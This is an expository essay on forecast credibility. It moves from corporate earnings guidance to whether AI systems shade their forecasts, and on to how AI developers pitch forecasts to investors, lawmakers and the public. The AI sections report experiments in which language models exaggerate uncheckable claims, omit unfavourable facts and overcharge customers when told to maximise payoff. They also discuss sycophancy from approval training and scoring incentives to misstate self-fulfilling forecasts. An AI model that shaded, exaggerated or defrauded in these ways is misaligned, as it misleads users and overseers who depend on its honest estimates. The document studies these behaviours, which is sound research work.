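When investors have a record of past forecasts, they use it to judge new ones. Hutton and Stocken (2021), in *Prior forecasting accuracy and investor reaction to management earnings forecasts*, found that a forecast's credibility depends on how accurate the company's earlier forecasts were. *Capital Market Consequences of Managers' Voluntary Disclosure Styles* found that the record of the individual manager matters too. Share prices respond more to a forecast when the manager's past forecasts were more accurate, and also when investors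 are more uncertain about the company.

The length of the record matters too. Chen, Francis and Jiang (2005), in *Investor learning about analyst predictive ability*, found that investors' reactions to an analyst's forecasts increase with the accuracy of the analyst's record multiplied by its length. If an investor gives her first impression of a forecaster as much weight as 20 past forecasts, the record accounts for a sixth of her opinion after four forecasts and three quarters after 60. A new forecaster therefore gains little from being accurate and loses little from being wrong.

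Investors respond less strongly and more slowly to news from companies with poor forecasting records. Ng, Tuna and Verdi (2013), in *Management Forecast Credibility and Underreaction to News*, studied 23,822 forecasts by American companies between 1996 and 2008. They left out forecasts issued within three days of an earnings announcement, so that reactions to the results wouldn't distort the comparison. They sorted the rest into five groups by how far each forecast differed from the analysts' consensus, then compared the companies' share returns with those of companies of similar size.

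| Forecast compared with the consensus | Return in the three days around the forecast | Return in the next three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst group | −10.90% | −0.95% |
| Best group | +3.79% | +3.65% |

About half the response to very good news came after the first three days, compared with less than a tenth of the response to very bad news. Investors seem to have waited for proof before believing the good news. When companies announced the profits they had forecast, the difference in returns between the best and worst groups widened by 0.88 percentage points in three days, about ten times as much as in an ordinary three-day period.

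A good forecasting record made investors' initial response to a company's news stronger. The immediate difference in returns between the best and worst news was 3.05 percentage points larger for companies with the most accurate past forecasts than for those with the least accurate. The difference that built up over the next three months was 3.01 points smaller. Investors therefore made up for much of their weaker initial response to companies with poor records within a few months, which suggests that their doubts were not justified on average.

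A delay can still be expensive. A company that sells $100 million of shares while the price is 3 per cent too low gives up about $3 million. But a company that doesn't need to sell shares during the delay loses much less, and so do executives who are keeping theirs.

Ng and his co-authors also tested other signs of credibility, with mixed results. For example, companies at greater risk of lawsuits didn't get a stronger immediate response, although their share prices drifted less afterward. The main measure, past accuracy, depends only on the size of a company's errors, so an honest company that was unlucky can lose as much credibility as a dishonest one. The formula represents this mistake as f.

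#### Companies that always beat the forecast

A company can also lose credibility by beating expectations too often. *Consistent Earnings Growth and the Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Koch and Park, 2011) describes research by Kross and colleagues (2010) on companies that regularly met or beat analysts' quarterly forecasts. These companies were more likely to guide analysts downward, which helped them maintain their record. Analysts gradually recognized the practice and reacted less to the downward guidance.

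Suppose a company expects to earn $1.00 a share, while analysts expect $1.05 and move only halfway toward the company's guidance. If the company issues guidance of $0.98, analysts lower their forecast to about $1.02, and a profit of $1.00 is now a miss. To get them down to $0.98, the company would have to issue guidance of $0.91, nine cents below what it expects, which is much easier to detect as an understatement. The analysts' partial response also hurts a company that sincerely expects $0.98, because they will remain too optimistic even if its guidance is honest.

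Koch and Park studied 8,335 annual forecasts from 1993 to 2004 and found that investors and analysts respond more to good news from companies whose profits have risen for several years in a row. These companies' forecasts were also more accurate, so the extra trust was at least partly justified. The extra trust was weaker when a company's balance sheet suggested that it had raised past profits through its accounting. But the trust came from the company's profits and not directly from its forecasting record, so a successful company may have credibility that it has never tested with a difficult forecast.

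### When shading is rewarded

The penalty for misleading investors can be weak, and investors sometimes reward it. Waseda University's *Firms Raise the Bar After Missing the Target* (2025) describes research by Hyonok Kim, Jungwon Min and Konari Uchida on 3,273 listed Japanese companies over 12 years. These companies have to publish annual profit forecasts, so investors can compare them with the results. Companies that missed their targets often responded by setting overly optimistic ones for the next year. Share prices rose when companies announced these new targets, although the companies went on to miss about 65 per cent of them.

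Investors probably didn't learn because a single company makes too few forecasts to reveal the pattern quickly. A company that set its target at the middle of the range it expected would miss about half the time. An investor looking at one company would need about 40 annual forecasts to distinguish that from missing 65 per cent of the time. The size of the misses would help, but a bad year for the whole economy would make them harder to interpret. Someone who compared thousands of companies could notice the pattern far sooner, and could then be suspicious of any company that raises its target after a miss.

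Kim, Min and Uchida found that companies were less likely to set inflated targets if they had large institutional shareholders, more attention from analysts or women on their boards. Uchida said that investors may begin to recognise the bias as a company misses more of its targets, and that their negative reactions can then restrain it. The rise in share prices may therefore be temporary. *Credibility of management earnings forecasts and future returns*, another study of Japanese companies, looked for such a correction by estimating how much of each initial forecast was at the managers' discretion. Companies whose forecasts were unusually high for their circumstances had below-normal share returns over the following 12 months. By then, executives or shareholders could already have sold at the higher price.

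None of this proves that the managers disbelieved their targets. *How and Why Do Managers Use Public Forecasts to Guide the Market?* (Charoenwong, Kimura and Kwan, 2020) has more direct evidence, because it compares Japanese companies' public forecasts with the ones they must give the government in confidential surveys. Both were too optimistic on average, but the public forecasts were less so. The difference was larger at companies under more shareholder pressure and at those whose executives received more of their pay as bonuses.

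The executives seem to have benefited. Greater public pessimism predicted better earnings surprises, higher share returns and higher executive pay, but not higher pay for ordinary employees. The public forecasts were also less biased on average than the confidential ones, measured against the profits that followed. An investor who judged companies only by their average errors could have rated a company more highly if it published a gloomier forecast than it believed. The confidential figures may not perfectly reflect what companies believed, but companies had less reason to use them to influence investors.

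A company may also be able to shed a bad reputation by replacing its chief executive. *Management reputation for credible financial reporting* (Amberger and Stocken, 2025) found that investors discount earnings news when a chief executive has both a strong incentive to misreport and a poor reputation for honest reporting. Because that reputation belongs to the executive, the company loses less, but an executive who hopes to run another company has more reason to be careful.

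Admitting uncertainty is another way to regain trust. *Forecast withdrawals and reporting reputation* (2022) examined managers who withdrew an earnings forecast because they no longer knew what to expect. Their companies' share prices fell immediately, but investors found their forecasts more credible after they resumed issuing them. Managers who revised their forecasts or left them unchanged didn't gain credibility. An impatient manager may still avoid withdrawing a forecast, because the share price falls before credibility improves.

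### Which forecasters have the most to lose?

A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day makes 84 forecasts in 12 weeks. A company that issues quarterly guidance needs 21 years to make that many, and a company preparing to launch its only product may never make a second launch forecast. Frequent forecasts tend to reduce what a company can gain from a single lie, because investors will soon have a newer figure.

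The outcomes also need to be clear. If a company says it "could well launch in 2027", investors can't show in 2028 that it was wrong, so d is close to zero however carefully they keep records. Rogers and Stocken studied only forecasts that gave a figure or a range, because these are easier to compare with the reported profit. Even a precise forecast is a weak test if the company can choose afterwards which definition of profit or launch to use.

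For the risk of losing trust to deter misleading forecasts, the forecaster must expect to be around for a long time, and each forecast should be settled soon. With δ = 0.9 and d = 0.5, the largest gain that this risk deters falls from 4.5 to about 3 if investors learn the truth after five periods instead of one, because the company keeps their trust in the meantime. If its managers also expect to leave within those five periods, they may have almost nothing to lose personally.

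Someone also has to track a forecaster's record and act on it. Analysts and large institutional shareholders helped restrain inflated targets in Japan, and Waseda University attributes this to their greater ability to spot patterns and demand accountability. Investors who remember only the latest forecast will miss a pattern that an analyst can see in 20 years of data. Investors must also be willing to respond less to the next forecast, even when it brings good news they would like to believe.

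These conditions can differ greatly between an AI system and its developer. A system can forecast hundreds of separate events in a day, and anyone who saves the answers can score them as the outcomes become known. A developer that publishes three dated projections a year would take 28 years to publish 84 of them.

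## Do AI systems shade their own forecasts?

Users can soon find out whether an AI system's forecasts run too high or too low, but finding out why is harder. When a company forecasts too high, researchers can look at what its managers had to gain. An AI system has no shares to sell or bonus to protect, so any motive to shade its forecasts must have another source.

### Where a motive could come from

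The simplest source of shading is an instruction from the operator, the business that runs the system. For instance, an operator may tell the system to keep investors confident. Anyone who can read the instructions can see that motive.

Training can also give a system an incentive to shade its forecasts. Developers often show people two answers to the same question and train the system to give more answers like the ones people choose. Someone comparing two forecasts about 2027 can't check them yet, so she may choose the one that sounds right to her. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) cites Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people were more likely to choose answers that matched their existing beliefs. Training on those choices can sometimes make a system more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

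Shading towards the user's beliefs would be easy to miss. Suppose training penalises a forecast q by (q − p)² for departing from the system's real estimate p, and by half of (q − u)² for departing from the user's own view u. The best forecast is then

q = (p + u/2) / 1.5.

Suppose a system estimates the probability of a launch at 0.30 but shifts its forecast a third of the way toward what each user believes. It would give 0.40 to a user who believes the probability is 0.60, and 0.20 to a user who thinks the launch is impossible. The two forecasts average 0.30, so a researcher who pooled them would find no bias.

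Hörner and Onuchic's own model is more encouraging about training for approval. A judge with a rough idea of the answer chooses between two chatbots, one that knows the answer and one that knows nothing. Each gains only by being chosen. In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the informed chatbot tells the truth, because she picks the more extreme answer whenever both fit what she knows. If she tossed a coin instead, the chatbots would gain by moving towards moderate answers, which she is more likely to find plausible. Real raters may not follow her rule, and a real chatbot, unlike the informed one in the model, cannot know for certain whether a launch will be on time.

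A motive to shade a forecast can also come from the goal of a longer task. Suppose an operator asks an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps on its own, to secure funding for a product. If the agent writes a launch forecast as one of those steps, a higher figure may help it reach the goal, even though nobody asked it to exaggerate.

### Errors without a motive

AI systems also make biased and inconsistent forecasts when there is nobody to influence. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models give probabilities that contradict one another. A gambler can combine bets at contradictory odds for a guaranteed profit, which is called a Dutch book. GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 questions about each of 100 stock-days (one stock on one day). On 48 of the stock-days, its answers allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1 per cent of the money staked. Rounding alone could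 have produced at most 0.005 per cent.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' forecasts with prices in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Most models gave lower probabilities than the market to events that happened. Llama 4 Scout's forecasts remained cautious even when market prices implied near certainty. A company that published such forecasts might appear to be deliberately lowering investors' expectations when it was only passing on the model's tendency.

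To tell shading from errors like these, a researcher has to change what the system stands to gain, keep everything else the same, and see whether its answer changes.

### When the stake is spelled out

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models in the Crawford-Sobel game. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and its own preference gap b, then sent a short message to a receiver whose best action was to match the number.

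With no gap, every model reported the number exactly. With a gap of b, the models added b to the number. At b = 0.01, 99.5 per cent of their reports were within 0.002 of the true number plus b. This matches the pattern of q = p + k/2, the best report for a forecaster with a stake in the audience's optimism. The reports were almost the same whether the instructions emphasised honesty or the model's own payoff.

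| Gap b | Most ranges possible in theory | Information predicted | Information in the models' messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

(A score of 0 means that the message is unrelated to the number, and 1 means that it reveals the number fully. The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its answers.)

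It isn't clear that adding b was dishonest. Most messages were bare numbers, and "0.42" could be either a false report that the number is 0.42 or a request for an action of 0.42. A receiver who took it as a report would choose the action that best met the model's objective. But the receiver in this experiment was a statistical procedure fitted to the models' own messages, so it could subtract b and recover the true number, and the models gained nothing by exaggerating.

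Being vague would have made the models worse off, because a sender loses less when the receiver learns the exact number than when it gets only a range. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore conclude that their experiment can't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

Some of the models could do this. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. When the instructions gave the number of ranges to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent. The four other models almost never did. The researchers' first analysis missed this because their software read the label "Interval 7" as the number 7. It classified GPT-5.5 as using two ranges in a case where the model had stated the correct seven in 80 per cent of its messages. The researchers found the mistake by scoring the text of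 the messages directly.

The models in the experiment reported a number they could see rather than making a forecast, so anyone who also had the number could spot every exaggeration. An exaggerated launch forecast is harder to catch.

### Claims that someone can check

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested five models on claims that were partly checkable. Each model acted as a sender, making claims to another model, the receiver, on behalf of a job applicant, an insurance claimant or a used-car seller. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts about its case. Half of them were checkable, but the receiver could make only a few checks. Each claim reduced the sender's payoff, and a false claim exposed by a check brought a penalty.

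The results for the cases with 12 facts were:

| Sender | Facts left out | Falsehood about checkable facts | Exaggeration of uncheckable facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

(The scores give more weight to facts that mattered more to the sender's payoff.)

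Three of the four models that made false claims made them more often when nobody could check. GPT-4.1 mini, the only non-reasoning model of the five, made no false claims but left out about half of the important information.

The researchers then changed the rules for one pair, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When they removed all checks and made claims free, Grok made far more false claims. When the receiver could see the truth about anything Grok mentioned, Grok told few lies but left out unfavourable facts. The receiver judged the case most accurately with full checking and least accurately with none. Theories of cheap talk and verifiable disclosure predict this pattern, but a single pair of models is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

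Senders should gain little by leaving facts out if the receiver assumes the worst about them, but the receivers mostly didn't. In the cases with 24 facts, senders left out at least half of what mattered to them, and at least three of the five receivers guessed the missing facts at about their average value. This mistake prevents unravelling from starting. All the facts in this study were already settled, so it tested claims rather than forecasts.

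#### Experts whose customers can't judge the work

As with a mechanic's diagnosis, someone who pays for a forecast may not be able to tell, even afterwards, whether it was honest. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such a market with four experts and four customers, all run by GPT-5.1. Each customer had a small problem or a big one and couldn't tell which. An expert could provide a cheap treatment that solved only the small problem or an expensive one that solved both, and in the basic version could charge the high price for either treatment.

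In one-round markets, experts instructed to maximise their own payoff always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price, and so did experts given no objective. Instructing them to care about fairness, or about the total payoff of expert and customer, removed almost all of the fraud. The version without an objective wasn't quite neutral, however, because the prompt included an instruction to act as a participant and find a strategy, and the rules of the game specified what participants earned.

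Reputation did not reliably protect customers. In some markets lasting 16 rounds, customers could recognise each expert and remember how it had treated them. When the experts' objective was their own payoff, customers earned $55 in total if they could recognise experts and $160 if they couldn't. When the experts had no stated objective, customers earned more if they could recognise them ($184) than if they couldn't ($103). Customers kept returning to dishonest experts as long as prices were low, so cheating had little effect on future business.

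Erlei and Meub tested only GPT-5.1, and the experts chose treatments and prices instead of making forecasts. But the model was almost always dishonest under one instruction and almost always honest under another, which is a reason not to treat honesty as a fixed property of a model.

### Training and prompting a system to persuade

An operator that wants to influence an audience may train a model to persuade, not just instruct it to. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, by rewarding it when another model moved towards a target opinion. The reward depended only on the other model's final opinion, not on whether the claim was true. This corresponds to the formula for a forecaster with a stake when only the influence payoff remains.

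The researchers measured opinions on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Over three rounds of argument, the small model moved its receiver by 0.21 points before training and 0.38 points after it. Training also increased the model's effect on two receivers it had not trained with, by about 0.3 points for one and less than 0.1 for the other. Larger models were more persuasive even without this training. DeepSeek-R1 moved the original receiver by 1.27 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved it by 1.04.

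The topics were controversial claims from online debates and similar sources, so these gains don't measure how far a model can move anyone's forecast. The receivers were also models. In a check of 149 conversations, 45 people judged that the receiver had mostly changed its opinion in a reasonable way, but human receivers might respond differently.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of persuasion in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the main studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate study, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to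 charity. Those who had talked to an AI system gave nearly 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser.

The AI systems seem to have won because they wrote so much. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent.

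Participants could barely tell which persuaders were misinforming them. There was a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. Accuracy varied widely between AI models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so persuasive systems aren't necessarily inaccurate.

The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But even a short-lived effect may last long enough to help someone sell shares this week. Hackenburg and colleagues tested effects on opinions and donations, and an investor reading a launch forecast might be more careful. She would also eventually learn whether the launch was on time, while people rarely find out whether an opinion about policy was right.

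### Better predictions with the same motive

AI may make companies' earnings forecasts more accurate without making them more honest. In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Accounting and Management Earnings Forecast*, Li, Ma and colleagues used job postings to identify companies that hired accountants with AI skills. They found that managers' forecasts became more accurate after a company adopted AI in accounting. The improvement seems to have come from using new information sooner and making fewer errors when the economy was uncertain. But AI didn't seem to reduce the intentional bias that came from managers' own incentives.

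Forecasts can become more accurate while the shading stays the same, because in q = p + k/2 a better model improves p, the estimate, but does not change k, the value of influence. The company in the earlier example has honest errors with a standard deviation of 10 cents a share and shades every forecast by five cents. If AI reduces the standard deviation to five cents, the average squared error falls from 125 to 50. The forecasts are still off by five cents on average, and the shading now accounts for half of the squared error instead of a fifth.

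Better prediction could still affect how much managers shade, in two opposing ways. Shading becomes easier to detect because there is less honest error to hide it. In this example, the average error reaches two standard errors after four quarters instead of 16. But a small understatement also becomes more useful. A manager who sets guidance two cents below the real estimate will beat that guidance about 58 per cent of the time when the standard deviation is 10 cents, and about 66 per cent when it is five. Li and colleagues' finding suggests that the risk of detection hasn't so far outweighed this benefit.

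The study is about managers whose accounting departments use AI. A person can still change the system's figure before publishing it, so the study doesn't show whether the AI systems themselves shaded any figures.

### Forecasts that cause what they predict

The motives to shade discussed so far come from something other than accuracy. But a system rewarded only for accuracy may also have reason to misstate a forecast if the forecast can change the outcome.

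Suppose a newspaper asks an AI system for the chance that shops will run out of cooking oil next week. If the newspaper prints nothing, the chance is 0.60. Readers who see a higher figure stock up, and readers who see a lower one don't bother. The chance therefore moves 40 per cent of the way from 0.60 towards the printed forecast q, which makes it 0.36 + 0.4q. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, analyses this kind of drift. With the Brier score, where lower is better, the results are:

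| Printed forecast | Chance of a shortage after printing | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.264 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.232 |
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.240 |

The only honest forecast is 0.60, because it is the only one that still matches the chance of a shortage after people have read it. But a forecast of 0.80 gets the best score. It raises the chance of a shortage to 0.68, which is still lower than the forecast.

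The Brier score normally prevents this. If p is the chance of a shortage and q is the forecast, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and the forecaster usually can't change the first term. Here, the forecast changes p. Publishing 0.80 moves p further from one half, where outcomes are hardest to predict, and reduces the first term from 0.240 to 0.218, while the misstatement adds only 0.014. If readers reacted a little more strongly, so that p moved halfway to the forecast, the forecaster would get the best score by predicting a shortage with certainty, which would raise the chance of one from 0.60 to 0.80.

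The system gains nothing from a shortage itself. If the original chance were 0.40, its best forecast would be 0.20, and the chance of a shortage would fall to 0.32. Shoppers would be better off despite reading a misleading forecast. Chan shows that under this kind of drift, no strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest forecast the best one unless the original chance is 0, 0.5 or 1.

An AI system's incentive to shade its forecasts depends on how developers train and reward it. A system that learns from past events can't change them, so that training doesn't reward it for influencing outcomes. The incentive arises when a developer scores the system on events that happen after people have read its forecasts, and the system learns which forecasts score well.

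#### Proposed fixes

One fix is to stop the system from taking its own influence into account. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study a developer who repeatedly retrains a model on the outcomes that followed its last version. (Their example is a bank that predicts a customer will default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.) In each round, the developer treats the latest outcomes as fixed and fits the model to them. If the system first forecasts a 0.90 chance of a shortage, the actual chance is 0.72. It then forecasts 0.72, and the chance is 0.65. The next forecast is 0.65, and the sequence settles at the honest 0.60. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles like this if outcomes don't react too strongly to the model and the scoring penalty has a suitable shape.

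When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast may be honest. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Savers react to the prediction, and forecasts of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90 would all turn out to be accurate. Retraining from a first forecast of 0.55 leads to 0.10, while retraining from 0.65 leads to 0.90. The expected Brier score is 0.09 in both cases, so it doesn't favour the forecast that makes a run less likely. The newspaper therefore needs a criterion besides honesty to decide which forecast to print.

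Oesterheld and colleagues also looked for a scoring rule under which honest forecasts would score best. For questions with two possible outcomes, they found rules that keep any misstatement of the probability as small as the designer likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But these rules need very uneven stakes. A forecaster might stand to gain or lose millions of dollars on accuracy near a probability of two thirds, but only a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the misstatement arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the forecast that scored best under the Brier score was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

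Chan's solution is to audit the forecaster. In the shortage example, if the expected penalty from an audit is 0.6 times the squared difference between the printed forecast and the original chance, the best forecast falls from 0.80 to 0.65. As the penalty grows, the best forecast approaches 0.60 but never reaches it. If the forecaster received flat pay and faced the same audits, its best forecast would be 0.60, because it would no longer gain from a good score. Chan points out that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an AI system. The auditor would also need a rough estimate of the original chance, which is what the newspaper wanted from the forecaster.

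*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum competition between forecasters. A forecaster would then have less reason to make a shortage easier to predict, because doing so would help its rival too. Other researchers have suggested asking how likely an event would be if nobody read the forecast. That removes the forecast's influence, but the newspaper can check the answer only in weeks when it doesn't print a forecast.

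Calibration is not a sufficient safeguard. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however its forecasts affect the outcomes. Economists had doubted since the 1920s that this was possible. But the paper also shows that such forecasts can be useless. Suppose that forecasting a 50% chance of a shortage worries shoppers enough to cause shortages half the time, while forecasting a zero chance would keep everyone calm and prevent all shortages. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so someone who compared the 50% forecasts with the outcomes would conclude that the forecaster was honest and the market unpredictable.

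### The missing experiment

The most direct test of shading would be to ask a model for a private forecast and then have it write about the same event for an outside audience. None of the experiments described here did that, and published tests of this kind are hard to find. AI agents reportedly tend to say one thing in public and another elsewhere when the audience's reaction has consequences for them, which is a good reason to run such a test.

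To test an AI system for shading, researchers could give it the same evidence twice and change only who will read the forecast, or what the operator stands to gain from it. This would be much easier than testing a finance director, who would remember her first answer. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) also changes one detail between prompts, but for a different purpose. It gives a model a company's public financial data and adds that an independent research group expects disappointing earnings. A second, otherwise identical prompt says that the group expects good earnings, and the paper measures how much the model's forecast changes.

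The researchers wouldn't have to wait for any launches. Suppose a model's answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, and mentioning investors raises them by 0.05 on average. With 32 answers to each version of the prompt, the difference would reach two standard errors. Detecting an exaggeration of that size from outcomes alone would take hundreds of launches. The researchers would still need to repeat the test on many different questions, because a model might shade forecasts about product launches but not about the weather.

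The comparison would reveal only the shading the system adds for an audience. If training for approval has already raised the private forecast from 0.30 to 0.40, both forecasts will contain that error, and researchers will need to compare them with outcomes to find it.

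## Which way do different audiences pull an AI developer's forecasts?

An AI developer has to forecast both how capable its systems will become and how much harm they could do, and the two are hard to separate. A model that finds security flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, so a claim that attracts the bank may also alarm a regulator.

An AI developer has two preference gaps for each audience, one for capability and one for danger, whereas the company with the launch letter had only one. The two gaps may point in different directions. Developers seldom say what they would like an audience to believe, so outsiders mostly have to infer it from what that audience can give the developer or take away.

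### Investors and customers

Investors provide more money when they expect AI systems to become more capable and more widely used. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has projected revenue of $284 billion in 2030, compared with $13 billion in 2025, according to The Information, a technology news site. Revenue would have to grow by about 85 per cent a year to reach that figure. At 60 per cent a year, it would be about $136 billion in 2030, less than half the projection.

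OpenAI's projections for advertising are bolder. It began testing advertisements in February 2026 and expected to earn $2.4 billion from them that year, $11 billion in 2027 and $102 billion in 2030. More than a third of its 2030 revenue would come from a business that was only just starting when OpenAI made the forecast.

Jim Chanos, an analyst known for his scepticism, suggested that OpenAI's projections might be "just guesses". Martin Peers of The Information advised the company to stop giving investors such long-range forecasts because he doubted that anyone could take them seriously. If he is right, OpenAI gains little by aiming high. But nobody outside the company can compare the projections with what its managers really expect, so they are evidence of optimism but not necessarily of deliberate exaggeration. Investors also can't check the largest figures until 2030, so the risk of losing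 trust does less to deter exaggeration.

A forecast of danger should have the opposite effect on investors, since accidents, lawsuits and new regulations would all reduce profits. Customers have similar reasons to prefer capable systems and avoid dangerous ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, addressed this risk in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The company wrote that any safety controversy, "actual or perceived", could significantly damage its business (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*).

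A warning can also advertise a product. In a passage about the risks of AI on its policy page, Anthropic mentions that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of new security flaws in widely used software, including operating systems and web browsers. A lawmaker may read that as a reason for regulation, while a company's head of security may see a reason to buy. Nothing on the page shows that Anthropic wrote the passage with customers in mind.

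### Recruits and safety staff

Engineers probably like to work on the most capable systems, so forecasting high capability should help a developer hire. Being frank about danger can also attract recruits who want to reduce it. According to The State of AI, the researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, though this is one person's account.

Coxon resigned within the year. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports his warning that leading AI developers are "gambling with our lives", and a colleague's estimate that the chance of human extinction from AI is more than 10 per cent. Recruits who join because a company takes danger seriously may also be the most likely to object in public if they come to think it doesn't.

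A developer's safety staff use forecasts to decide which safeguards to build, and they have to start before the model exists. If a safeguard takes nine months to build and the company forecasts that a dangerous ability is twelve months away, the staff have three months to spare. But if the ability arrives after six months, the safeguard will be three months late. The company as a whole gains from giving the staff an accurate forecast. However, a manager who has promised a launch date may prefer a forecast of low danger, because it gives the staff less reason to ask for a delay. This is an inference, as no published case shows a manager doing this.

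Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic warned investors that its models may improve faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them.

### Lawmakers and the public

In March 2025, when the White House science office was collecting advice for a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote in its submission that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It defined powerful AI as systems that, among other things, match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on complex tasks for days or weeks.

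Anthropic then asked the government to act on that forecast by testing models for threats to national security, tightening export controls on chips, adding 50 gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027 and using AI throughout government offices. An early date makes these requests more urgent. More electricity and government customers would also help Anthropic's business, and tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese rivals. Testing is different, because Anthropic said developers like itself should have to do it if there was evidence of serious danger. We can't tell from these requests whether the company would have given a later date if it had wanted nothing.

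Anthropic worded the date differently for different audiences. Its submission used the phrase "could emerge as soon as", but in a public post about the submission it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The first phrase gives the earliest plausible date, and someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of powerful AI by then can use it honestly, whereas "we expect" suggests a chance of more than half. Anthropic attributed this expectation to an October 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but he had written there that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might also take much longer.

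The public therefore got a firmer forecast than the officials who had asked for one. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* then reported that Amodei expected such systems to reach consumers as early as the following year. But this is weak evidence that Anthropic adjusted its forecast to suit its audience. The post linked to the full submission, where anyone could read the more cautious wording, and whoever summarised it may have been careless. The submission also includes a firm forecast, "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which allows until January 2029.

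Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has been unusually open about choosing words for their effect. At Google's developer conference in May 2026, he said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". (The singularity is a hypothetical point after which AI improves so quickly that nobody can predict what follows.) According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he later called some of his terms "a little bit provocative", partly because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare more urgently. He also said that governments and developers should speed up their work on safety.

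So persuasion shaped his wording, but he didn't say it shaped his dates. He still broadly expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, around 2030, and now thought 2029 was possible. He said this was because he had grown more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. He would be shading his forecast only if he privately expected a later date, and Axios doesn't report that he did. His audience at the conference also included software developers who might buy Google's models, and a sense that great change is near may help sell them, whatever he intended.

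The directions in the table below are inferences. The last column gives the documented evidence for each audience.

| Audience | Capability forecast that helps the developer | Danger forecast that helps the developer | Documented evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | Higher | Lower, except where the law requires disclosure | OpenAI projected a 22-fold rise in revenue over five years |
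| Customers | Higher | Usually lower | Anthropic expects safety controversies to hurt its business |
| Recruits | Higher | Higher, for people who want to work on safety | One researcher joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, then resigned |
| Lawmakers | Higher when it wants support, lower when it wants to avoid restrictions | Higher when it wants new rules, lower when it wants to release a model | Anthropic gave an early date alongside its policy requests |
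| The public | Higher when it wants attention | Higher for urgency, lower for acceptance | Hassabis said he chose provocative terms to create urgency |
| Its own safety staff | Accurate | Accurate for the company, perhaps lower for a manager with a deadline | Anthropic says its models may outpace its safety measures |

A developer can give revenue projections to investors, policy submissions to officials and essays to the public, and change the emphasis each time. If it had to make one public forecast, some of the pressures from these audiences would cancel out, as they did for the finance director who wanted to push a fund and a union in opposite directions. A prospectus is harder to tailor because investors, regulators, journalists and staff can all read it.

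### What Anthropic told investors about danger

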